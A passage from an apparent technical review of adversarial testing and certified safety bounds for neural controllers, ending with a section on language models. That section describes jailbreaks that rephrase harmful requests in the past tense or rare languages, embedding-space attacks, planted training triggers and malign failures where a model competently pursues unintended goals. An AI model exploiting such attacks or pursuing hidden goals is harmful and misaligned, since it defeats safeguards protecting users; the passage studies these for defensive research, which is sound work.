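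For the humanoid, finding a failure took 77 hours with random tests and six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method was to rerun the starting states that had caused failures in training, but it never found a failure for one of the humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those states but could still fall when started from others.

The predictor works only if strong agents fail in ways related to the failures of weak ones. Suppose a beginner crashes on sharp bends, while the fully trained driver handles every bend but goes too fast on a long, bumpy straight and loses control. A predictor trained on the beginner's crashes would direct the search to the bends. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also searched only among starting states that can occur under the usual distribution.

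### An attacker that learns alongside the controller

Other methods choose the outside influences throughout the scenario as well as its start. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained two neural networks against each other. The attacker controls the environment and the defender controls the system. For each short window of time, a formula computes a safety margin R, which is positive when the system obeys every rule and negative when it breaks one. The training objective is

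min over attackers of [ max over defenders of Σ R(window) ],

a version of the min-max objective of adversarial training for whole scenarios. In each round, the attacker takes one learning step and the defender takes two. This ratio matters because an attacker that improves too quickly can prevent the defender from learning anything.

In one experiment, the defender balanced a pole on a cart while following a moving target, and the attacker controlled the target and the friction. The defender stayed within its limits in all 1,000 ten-second tests against the trained attacker, while a conventional controller failed a few. In another experiment, the attacker drove the car in front and braked or accelerated suddenly, and the defender, driving the car behind, learned to keep a safe distance.

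By the 3/n rule, 1,000 tests without a failure show that the defender fails in less than 0.3% of scenarios of this kind against this attacker. A different attacker could make the defender fail more often, and Bortolussi and colleagues say that their controller has no worst-case guarantee.

The objective can also hide a brief failure because it adds up the margins. A training run has 31 windows. A run with a margin of 1 in 30 windows and a violation of 2 in the other scores 28, while a run with a constant margin of 0.5 breaks no rule but scores only 15.5. Bortolussi and colleagues chose the sum because judging a whole run by one bad stretch would also penalise the parts the controller handled well.

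### Hard scenarios that are still solvable

An attacker with enough freedom can make the task impossible. If it can place walls in a maze, it will simply wall off the goal, and the learner gains nothing from failing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by training a second agent on the same levels (a level is one configuration of the environment). The attacker maximises the regret:

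regret = second agent's score − learner's score.

| Level | Learner's score | Second agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard but solvable | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that minimises the learner's score chooses the impossible level, while one that maximises regret chooses the hard but solvable one. As the learner improves, the attacker has to find new levels where the second agent still does better than the learner. The method is called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design).

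Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the largest true regret selects a controller that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that such a controller exists and that success and failure are clearly separated in score. Success wherever possible is a sensible form of the domain requirement for driving, where some collisions are unavoidable.

In practice, the second agent only approximates the best possible controller. If both agents fail on a level that an expert could solve, the measured regret is zero and the attacker does not select that level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, also found that PAIRED often produced simple race tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

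Their alternative builds on *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which leaves the creation of levels to a random generator and chooses which ones to repeat. It gives each level a score for how much the agent could still learn from it. The probability of replaying level i is

(1 − ρ) × (share based on its score) + ρ × (share based on the time since its last use).

Suppose three levels have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and the agent last played them 2, 5 and 13 episodes ago. If the shares are proportional to these numbers and ρ = 0.1, the replay probabilities are 55%, 29.5% and 15.5%. The second term favours levels the agent hasn't played recently, because scores go out of date as the agent changes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses a rule of this form and describes the method as widely adopted.

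Jiang and colleagues replaced the original score with estimates of regret that need no second agent. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current predicted return. If the highest return is 8 and the predicted return is 3, the estimate is 5. A level that the agent has never solved gets a low estimate, even if a better agent could solve it.

They also made a surprising change, which was to stop training on newly generated levels. The agent plays each new level once to obtain a score, but learns only from replays. Their analysis treats training as a game in which a regret-maximising teacher chooses the level with probability p and a random generator chooses it otherwise. At equilibrium, when neither the agent nor the teacher can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's largest regret is within

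2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best possible, where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest returns. For returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 1 at p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing, and 0.1 at p = 0.95. Learning only from replays corresponds to p = 1, where the gap disappears. In experiments, the change improved results on mazes designed by people and on copies of Formula 1 tracks, none of which the agents had seen in training.

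The theorem assumes that the teacher can find the level with the highest regret and that training reaches an equilibrium, and neither is certain with neural networks. Replay can choose only among levels the generator has already produced, so it cannot repeat a rare dangerous layout until the generator happens to create one.

When other agents are involved, an environment may be dangerous only with a particular opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) therefore describes a method, MAESTRO, that selects environments and opponents in pairs.

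### An attacker that reads the controller's code

A language model can replace the attacker network if the controller is an ordinary program. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, used one AI agent to write a robot's control program and another to look for weaknesses in it. If the program locates objects only at the start, for example, the attacker can propose a scene in which an object moves halfway through. The first agent then revises the program, and the system keeps the revision only if the revised program succeeds more often on the new scene and no less often on any earlier one.

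The attacker's score for a scene is

(1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ is the success rate before the revision and s₁ is the rate two rounds later. A scene that goes from 0% to 80% success earns 0.8. An impossible scene earns nothing, and one that goes from 90% to 100% earns only 0.01. Like regret, the score favours problems that the controller can learn to solve.

Yoo and colleagues tested three existing systems for writing robot programs on altered scenes not used in the revisions. Adding the attacker raised the systems' success rates by 14% to 20%. With the researchers' own system, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 reached 82.6% with the attacker, while the stronger Fable 5.2, which cost about three times as much, reached 71.1% without it.

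### Go programs that new attackers still beat

A controller that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. The board game Go is a good test of this because its exact rules make the simulator perfect. In 2022, researchers trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although the attacker loses to amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then captures the ring.

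Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written positions based on the attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and built a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often each program lost to attackers that were not used in its training. A larger search makes a program stronger, and KataGo is superhuman with a search of only 64 positions per move.

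| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, and it used another version of the ring attack. People find the differences between versions subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. The program had evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

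The defence did make attacks harder. The same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still succeed, since learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

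Robot controllers provide some evidence that defences can carry over to new tasks. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) took the changes that adversarial training had made to a robot controller on one set of tasks and applied them to controllers for two other sets. With both cameras under attack, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one set and from 10.0% to 68.6% on the other. Combining changes from several sets raised these figures to 95.4% and 79.4%. The defence was tested on new tasks but against only one type of attack, so these results do not resolve the problem found in Go.

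### The cost in ordinary performance

Preparing for the worst case can also make a robot worse at its job. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a robot that follows a person using 541 laser distance readings. They trained its network never to drive forward when readings showed an obstacle within 20 cm, and enforced this rule with proved bounds. The mildest version of the rule applied when three neighbouring readings were that short, while the stricter versions required only one.

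| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Real-world scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mild rule | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Stricter rule | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest rule | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but the researchers could construct laser readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks trained with the rule were immune to this. At the two milder levels, they failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers.

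In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models with newer training methods. In a driving simulator, most ordinarily trained networks completed 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training against larger image changes caused crashes even in these familiar conditions, and no adversarially trained network could handle autumn and night driving. The researchers concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

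Their own results on hand gestures are more encouraging. With ordinary training, the largest network recognised 85.9% of new test images and 20.8% of attacked validation images. With the best adversarial method, it recognised 88.9% and 89.7%. Adversarial training therefore didn't reduce the large network's test accuracy, though the best small network, with ordinary training, scored about five percentage points higher on the test images, at 94.1%.

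The size of the drawback also depends on what the search is allowed to change. Lechner and colleagues altered every pixel slightly in the worst direction, which rarely happens on a road. Yoo and colleagues changed camera views and object positions, which vary in ordinary use, and their robots succeeded more often in unseen scenes.

### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods search only the scenarios the simulator can produce. If the buses in a driving simulator have no folding stop arm, no attacker, replay rule or failure predictor can find that the car drives past a school bus with its arm extended. That scenario has zero weight, just as an input missing from the training set does under reweighting.

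The limits are often explicit. In Yoo and colleagues' work, the attacker can change a scene only through a fixed set of functions, each with a permitted range. In the cart-and-pole experiment, the attacker could change the friction and the target but not, for example, delay the sensor. Developers choose these ranges before the search begins, so they have to foresee the kind of danger, though not the particular case.

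A simulator can also contain the right scenario and get its physics wrong. Let g be the signed violation, which is negative when there is headroom, and suppose the simulated value is within Δ of the real one in every scenario. Then

real g ≤ simulated g + Δ,

so the controller needs headroom of more than Δ in its worst simulated scenario. If simulated stopping distances can be wrong by two metres, the simulated car must always stop with more than two metres to spare. Developers can estimate Δ by repeating some scenarios on the real system, but the largest error may lie in one that is too dangerous to repeat.

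Simulator errors matter more in a worst-case search. A search for the largest simulated violation tends to select scenarios where the simulator exaggerates the danger and miss those where the simulator understates it. Testing the discovered failures on the real system reveals the exaggerations, but not the dangers the search missed.

Failures found in simulation can still occur on physical robots. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used simulation to design an object that disrupts robot controllers, then placed it in front of a physical robot. Success at grabbing a roller fell from 55% to 23% with one controller and from 76% to 36% with another. Across two tasks, the object kept 82% to 84% of its simulated effect. This supports using simulators to find failures, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence of safety, because the physical tests covered only an attack that had already worked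 in simulation.

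## Bounding the worst case over the whole input domain

A search can find failures but cannot prove that there are none, whereas a certified bound can, because it holds for every input in a region. Venzke and colleagues calculated the largest violation with an optimiser, but this method is too slow to repeat throughout the training of a large network. Faster methods calculate an upper bound that may be well above the true maximum.

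### Pushing a range through a network

Suppose a small network sets a generator's output y, in hundreds of megawatts, from the demand x, which runs from −1 (lowest) to 1 (highest). It has two ReLU units:

z₁ = 2x, z₂ = 2x − 1, y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The network's output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. It never exceeds the generator's limit of 1.2, so the network is safe. We can see this from the formula because there are only two units, but we need a systematic method for a network with hundreds.

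The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) traces to two papers from 2018. It calculates a range for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that computes Wz + b. If the input range has centre μ and radius r, the output range has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, we apply the function to both ends of the range.

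| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| z₁ | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| z₂ | −1 | 2 | −3 to 1 |
| ReLU(z₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| ReLU(z₂) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 to 2 |

The ceiling of 2 is above the limit of 1.2, so this calculation does not prove the network is safe. The ceiling is too high because it combines the largest value of ReLU(z₁), which occurs only at x = 1, with the smallest value of ReLU(z₂), which occurs only when x ≤ 0.5. No single input produces both. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that such overestimates grow from layer to layer.

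### Linear bounds and splitting

CROWN, a widely used method, gives a tighter ceiling by keeping track of how each quantity depends on x. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line for the first unit is 2(2x + 2)/4 = x + 1, and the lower line for the second is α(2x − 1). Together they give

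y ≤ x + 1 − α(2x − 1).

With a slope of α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the ceiling is 1.5 for every input. The ceiling would be 2 with α = 0 and 3 with α = 1. Basic CROWN chooses slopes by a fixed rule, while a refinement called α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent.

A ceiling of 1.5 is still too high, but splitting the domain at x = 0 completes the proof. In the left half, both units are off and y is 0. In the right half, the first unit is always on, so its output is exactly 2x. With α = 1 for the second unit,

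y ≤ 2x − (2x − 1) = 1.

The ceiling is now the true maximum. Intervals alone would need many more pieces. On the flat stretch between x = 0.5 and x = 1, a piece of width w has a ceiling of 1 + 2w, so a proof would need pieces no wider than 0.1.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verification program combines these steps. The program first searches for a counterexample using gradients. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds for the whole domain, which takes about as long as calculating a gradient. It then splits any region whose bound is inconclusive, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

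Splitting input ranges works best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 99 loads once would create 2⁹⁹ pieces. When there are many inputs, the program can instead split on whether individual units are on or off, but the number of combinations can also grow exponentially.

### A penalty on points nobody has sampled

The upper bound on the largest violation is a formula in the network's weights, so training can lower it by gradient descent. Certified training uses this bound, which may be above the true maximum, whereas adversarial training uses a violation found by search, which may be below it.

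The one-load grid network shows the difference. Its spike, which starts at 80.1 MW and ends at 80.9 MW, has the formula

k[ReLU(x − 80.1) − 2 ReLU(x − 80.5) + ReLU(x − 80.9)].

With k = 25, the spike is 10 MW high. A penalty at the training points misses it, but interval bounds over the whole range from 60 to 100 MW give a ceiling of k(19.9 + 19.1), or 975 MW. That is nearly 100 times the spike's actual height, but the ceiling is proportional to k, so training that lowers it also shrinks the spike.

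Such training can also change parts of the network that were already safe. In the two-unit example, interval bounds would penalise a network that never breaks its limit.

### Certified training on grids of up to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues added a certified penalty to the training of neural networks for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. They compared two designs. A "power network" predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which line flows and generator outputs follow by algebra. CROWN can compute bounds through the algebra but not through the solver's repeated calculations, so they could check every limit only for the voltage network.

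Training ran for 1,000 passes through 40,000 examples. The first 50 used only the ordinary loss and penalties at the training points. The researchers then added ceilings on voltages and line currents, and after 300 passes they added ceilings on generator outputs. This order helps because the generator bounds depend on products of voltages and currents, so they become tighter once the voltages and currents have narrower ranges.

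After training, a stronger verifier searched for the lowest upper bound on the violation that it could prove. It tested whether the violation could exceed a threshold, lowered the threshold after proving that it could not, and raised it after a counterexample or a timeout. The search had a time limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

The table compares voltage networks trained with and without the certified penalty. Sampled figures are the largest violations among 5,000 test inputs. All figures are in per unit, or multiples of a base value. The base is the nominal voltage for voltage and usually 100 MW for power.

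| Grid | Generators: sampled, without → with | Generators: certified, without → with | Voltage: sampled, without → with | Voltage: certified, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

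The certified figures are upper bounds, not measured failures. On the 793-bus grid, the verifier could not prove a bound lower than 3,820 per unit in the time allowed. That would be 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's entire nominal load.

The true worst case lies between the sampled and certified figures. For the generators on the largest grid, it was between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. Training with the penalty therefore allowed a much stronger guarantee, but it may not have reduced the true worst case. In every row, the certified figure with the penalty is at or above the sampled maximum without it, so the true worst case could have stayed the same or risen. Some sampled maxima did rise, including the generator violation on the 57-bus grid and the voltage violation on the 793-bus grid.

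A further test confirmed that the upper bounds are loose. Giraud and colleagues shrank the range of each load towards a single value and recalculated the bounds. For the power networks, nearly all the bounds fell almost to zero. For the voltage networks, large bounds remained even when the ranges were extremely small, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of bounding the nonlinear grid equations.

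The clearest success was on the 57-bus grid, where the verifier proved that no demand pattern in the domain overloads a line. On the other grids, the upper bounds on line overloads fell at least sevenfold. The researchers acknowledge that a voltage violation of up to 0.35 on the largest grid is still too large for widespread use. They argue that generator violations matter less because operators can cap a generator at its limit, although other generators must then make up the difference.

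On the largest grid, the certified penalty increased training time from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. It also made the voltage network less accurate at balancing supply and demand locally. Averaged over individual loads, the predicted voltages matched 84.9% of active power demand, down from 89.5%.

The penalty averages the ceilings over all components of the same type, so it can leave a few of them large. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had ceilings below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one had a ceiling of 10.8%.

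### Bounding where a robot can go next

A controller's action affects its next input, so a bound on a single action is not enough. One approach is to bound all the states the system can reach in one step, use that range as the next input, and repeat. But the overestimates accumulate, so the range may become too wide to be useful after many steps.

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, checked a single step from every possible state instead of long sequences of steps. This is enough because a robot that starts safe stays safe if no step from a safe state can lead to an unsafe one. They trained a controller for a simulated rectangular robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. They divided its possible positions and orientations into cells and used interval bounds to find where it could be one step after starting in each cell. The training penalty measured how far these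 predicted ranges extended beyond the safe cells.

The method splits a cell only if the robot might leave the safe region from it. For the first controller this took 6,990 cells, about half as many as a uniform grid with equally fine cells would need. After 50 rounds of retraining, the total volume of predicted states outside the safe region had fallen by 84.6%. It fell by 54.4% with the same network but coarser cells, and by 30.9% with a smaller network and fine cells.

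None of the controllers was provably safe, but the remaining volume shows where collisions are possible and bounds how severe they can be. The training loss, which mainly measures how closely the robot imitates its safe demonstrations, rose by 6% to 7%.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function can reduce the proof to a check along the edge of a safe region. It is a function B of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and increases over time wherever it equals zero. A system that starts with B above zero can then never enter an unsafe state.

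Take a car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v. Let

B = d − v²/14,

which is zero when the car would have to brake at 7 m/s² to stop just in time. Suppose the controller brakes at 8 m/s² whenever B is zero. The distance then changes at a rate of −v and the speed at a rate of −8, so B changes at a rate of

−v + (2v/14) × 8 = v/7.

This is positive for any moving car, so the car never hits the wall. The proof covers every future moment without simulation.

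For complicated systems, developers train a neural network to act as the barrier function and retrain it on counterexamples found by searches and by a verifier that checks the conditions over whole regions. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses the same loop, with three search methods and a verifier, for Lyapunov functions, a related kind of certificate.

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) applied this loop to neural networks that keep a simulated car on its path. They divided the area around the barrier into small cells and checked whether B was certain to increase in each. In their simplest simulation, 99% of the barrier passed after 50 rounds of retraining. In a simulation with sideways slip, 86% passed after 440 rounds, up from less than half at the start. In a detailed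 racing simulator, 91% passed after 587 rounds.

A barrier with gaps does not prove safety, since the car could leave through a gap. Qin and colleagues suggest using the known gaps to warn a human driver before the car reaches one. Even the certified parts depend on an estimate of the car's motion, which the researchers made from simulator samples by assuming that the motion changed smoothly between them. In the two harder simulations, their barrier used only the car's distance and angle from the path, and they filled in its speed and other variables from similar recorded states.

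### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V can prove that a system returns to a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and at each step it must satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current state),

where κ is a fixed fraction. With κ = 0.1, V more than halves every seven steps. The condition has to hold wherever V is below a chosen threshold, and the next state must remain inside the domain that the verifier checks.

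Training on counterexamples can leave this condition difficult to verify even when it is true. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that this training lowers the violation at individual states without tightening the bounds around them. They instead trained on boxes of states that together cover the whole domain. The loss includes a certified bound for each box and the worst violation that a gradient search finds inside it. After every pass, the algorithm splits the boxes it cannot yet verify.

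A separate term in the loss rewards a large safe region. Without it, training could make V exceed the threshold almost everywhere. The condition would then apply to hardly any states, and the controller would meet the safety requirement without being useful.

For a simulated drone with six state variables, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% needed no further splitting. The verifier completed the proof in 49 seconds. The best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples, took 1.1 hours and proved safety for a region one-sixteenth as large.

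Even with this method, the proved region covers a small part of the domain when there are many state variables. The next table groups the nine test systems, and its last column gives the volume of each proved region as a fraction of the domain's volume.

| State variables | Pieces checked in final proof | Share of domain with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (four systems) | 12 to 78,000 | 39–88% |
| 4 (two systems) | 18,000 to 134,000 | 8–52% |
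| 6 (two systems) | 41 million to 154 million | about 1% |
| 8 (one system) | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

The systems differ in more than the number of variables, and there may be some states from which no controller can recover. Still, it is clear from the numbers why Shi and colleagues call low dimension a limitation of their own and earlier work. They also assumed that the equations of motion were known exactly.

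### Controllers that see through a camera

A camera image has far more than eight variables, and no simple equation gives the image a car's camera will capture from a given position. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. Its inputs are the vehicle's state s, which includes its distance from the lane centre and its heading, and ten numbers z that represent lighting, road texture and other variations. The verifier can then bound the controller's actions over all values of z.

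The guarantee rests on the following assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under visual conditions ω, and let g(s, z) be the generated image. For every s and ω, there must be some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

For every image the camera could record, the generator must be able to produce an image within ε of it. If it can, a proof that covers all images within ε of any generated image also covers the real ones.

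Covering every possible starting state would be too expensive, so Ma and colleagues sampled them. For each sampled state, the verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever the values of z. If it succeeds for V of N independently sampled states, then with confidence 1 − δ,

P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

This is Hoeffding's bound again, counting successes instead of failures. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic over starting states but worst-case over generated images. With 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, the margin is 3 percentage points, so the formula cannot certify more than 97% safety, even if all 2,000 proofs succeed. The 3/n rule would certify 99.85% in that case.

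Training began with a controller that already drove well and penalised departures from its behaviour. A second penalty measured how far the proved range of positions could spread from the lane centre. The algorithm stored difficult starting states and drew the hardest ones more often. It used exponential weights based on a certified bound instead of the loss at one point. The training sequences started short and gradually lengthened.

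The researchers tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, a car in a driving simulator and a physical car at one-tenth scale. In each test, it gave a considerably higher certified probability of safety than three earlier training methods, and the vehicle stayed near the lane centre about as well.

For the physical car, the researchers adapted the image generator using only 400 labelled photographs. No finite set of photographs can establish that the generator covers every lighting condition or obstruction, and the paper gives no measured value of ε. The problem of unseen inputs has therefore moved from the controller to the image generator. The images were only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and Ma and colleagues say that handling high-resolution images needs further research.

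### Computing cost, formal requirements and limited domains

Certified methods still work best on small networks. The largest grid network that Giraud and colleagues verified had three hidden layers of 250 units. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) says that interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains and that exact solvers scale poorly. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes exact verification as difficult for large state spaces and deep networks, and uses bound propagation instead.

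The verifier also needs the safety requirement as a formula. This is easy for a line rating or the distance to a wall, but there is no formula for which images contain a pedestrian. The input domain must be bounded, because otherwise there is usually no useful bound on the output. For a controller, the proof depends on the equations of motion, so it may not hold for a real vehicle that moves differently.

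When nobody can write down the correct answer for every image, developers often certify small neighbourhoods around labelled examples. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that such certificates can provide little information about new inputs. It constructs families of data distributions in which points from different classes are always at least a minimum distance apart. For these distributions, some networks classify all the training and test data correctly but change their answer on nearly half of the points after a tiny disturbance.

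The construction places about half the data at the corners of an n-dimensional cube and uses the cube's surface as the decision boundary. A small random disturbance keeps a corner point inside the cube only if it moves the point inwards in all n coordinates, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 20 inputs, all but about one in a million disturbances change the answer.

A stable network with the same architecture also classifies all the data correctly, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. Both networks have zero ordinary loss, so minimising that loss does not favour the stable one. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could help, but checking every disturbance around each point may take too much computation when there are many inputs.

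They also proved that a network can be stable around every available example and still fail on a future one. For some distributions, the probability that a new point is unstable is k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k is a number set by the construction. With n = 20 and k = 1, this is about one in two million. A developer who certified the neighbourhoods of 100,000 examples would find no instability 95% of the time. The number of examples needed to find such points reliably grows exponentially with n.

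The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces them, and it uses artificial distributions. Random tests can still certify failure probabilities, and one in two million may be acceptable when nobody is looking for the unstable points. A proof over the whole domain would rule out unstable points, but for a classifier it would need a rule that gives the correct label for every input, which is what developers train the classifier to provide.

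## Reweighting and adversarial search in language models

Developers cannot obtain certified bounds for a language model, because its input can be any prompt and nobody has a formula for harm. They therefore mostly search for prompts that make the model fail and train it on those prompts.

### What changes when the input is text

A pixel or a power load can change by a tiny amount, whereas a prompt changes by at least one token. Two prompts can also mean the same thing without sharing a word. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may resist an elaborate attack and still answer the same harmful request when it is written in a less common language or in the past tense. A search among small edits to the training prompts would not find either version.

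A language model must not give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. It has no original answer to preserve, unlike an image classifier, which should give an altered photograph of a cat the same label as before. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts simply as possible triggers for harmful answers. Their violation function is another language model, which scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 1 and makes errors of its own. They count an attack as successful if the score is above 0.5.

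A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Researchers therefore also measure how often a model answers harmless requests. A common test, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. One asks how to "kill" a computer process.

### The argument for worst-case training

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets an unfamiliar situation and behaves erratically, from malign failures, in which it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought developers could not rule out every benign failure and did not need to, but he hoped they could rule out the malign ones.

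An example in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* shows how feedback on random cases can miss a serious mistake. Suppose an AI has to work out whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check its answer, we ask the AI the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers agree. We then pick one half at random and repeat until a single number is left, which a person checks by hand.

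Suppose the AI's only mistake is to believe that 1 is prime. Its answers all agree with one another, but the first one is wrong. The check by hand reveals the mistake only if the random choices end at the number 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Training therefore needs a way to focus on the inputs that matter.

Christiano proposed three techniques for this: adversarial training, verification and transparency, which means examining a model's internal workings. He expected each to be difficult.

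Adversarial training misses some failures however long the search runs. Christiano imagined a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a million times as much searching would find only about 20 more. Once many people use the model, together they search for far longer than any developer could.

There is no formula for harm that verification could check a model against. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, and proving that a faster model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. One critic objected that a proof might require running the slow model many more times than ordinary training does. Fewer runs could be enough if the safety property is much easier to satisfy than the task itself.

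Transparency could reveal that a model behaves well only under conditions that will not last. Christiano is optimistic because he thinks a model acquires its abilities through training, so a competent failure must use parts of the model that were active during training, where researchers can study them. But if developers repeatedly train away the failures they find, the remaining failures may be ones they cannot understand.

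A further objection is that developers cannot produce some triggering inputs at all, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048 in the earlier example. One answer is to let the search change the model's internal computation as well as its input. The search could then put the model directly into the state it would enter after recognising the factors. These changes need limits, because a search with full control over the computation could make any model fail.

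UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists such methods as possible alternatives to ordinary adversarial training. It includes two questions that are still open: whether these methods can remove triggers that an attacker planted in the training data, and whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would behave badly.

In an early experiment in 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors, some using software that suggested edits, looked for injuries the classifier missed. Training the classifier on these failures roughly doubled the time the contractors needed to find another, but didn't stop them from finding more.

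### Changing the internal representation of words

Searching for harmful prompts word by word is slow because gradient methods work on numbers, not words. But a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for changes to these embeddings with the gradient method used for images. Hu and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over words.

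For a prompt x, a harmful answer y and a refusal r, the search looks for the change δ that maximises

ln P(y | x + δ) − ln P(r | x + δ),

and training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this value. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.9, so the value is −4.5. If the search finds a change that makes these probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, the value rises to −0.5, and training pushes it down again. To keep the model from refusing everything, a second term penalises it for departing from its original answers to ordinary prompts.

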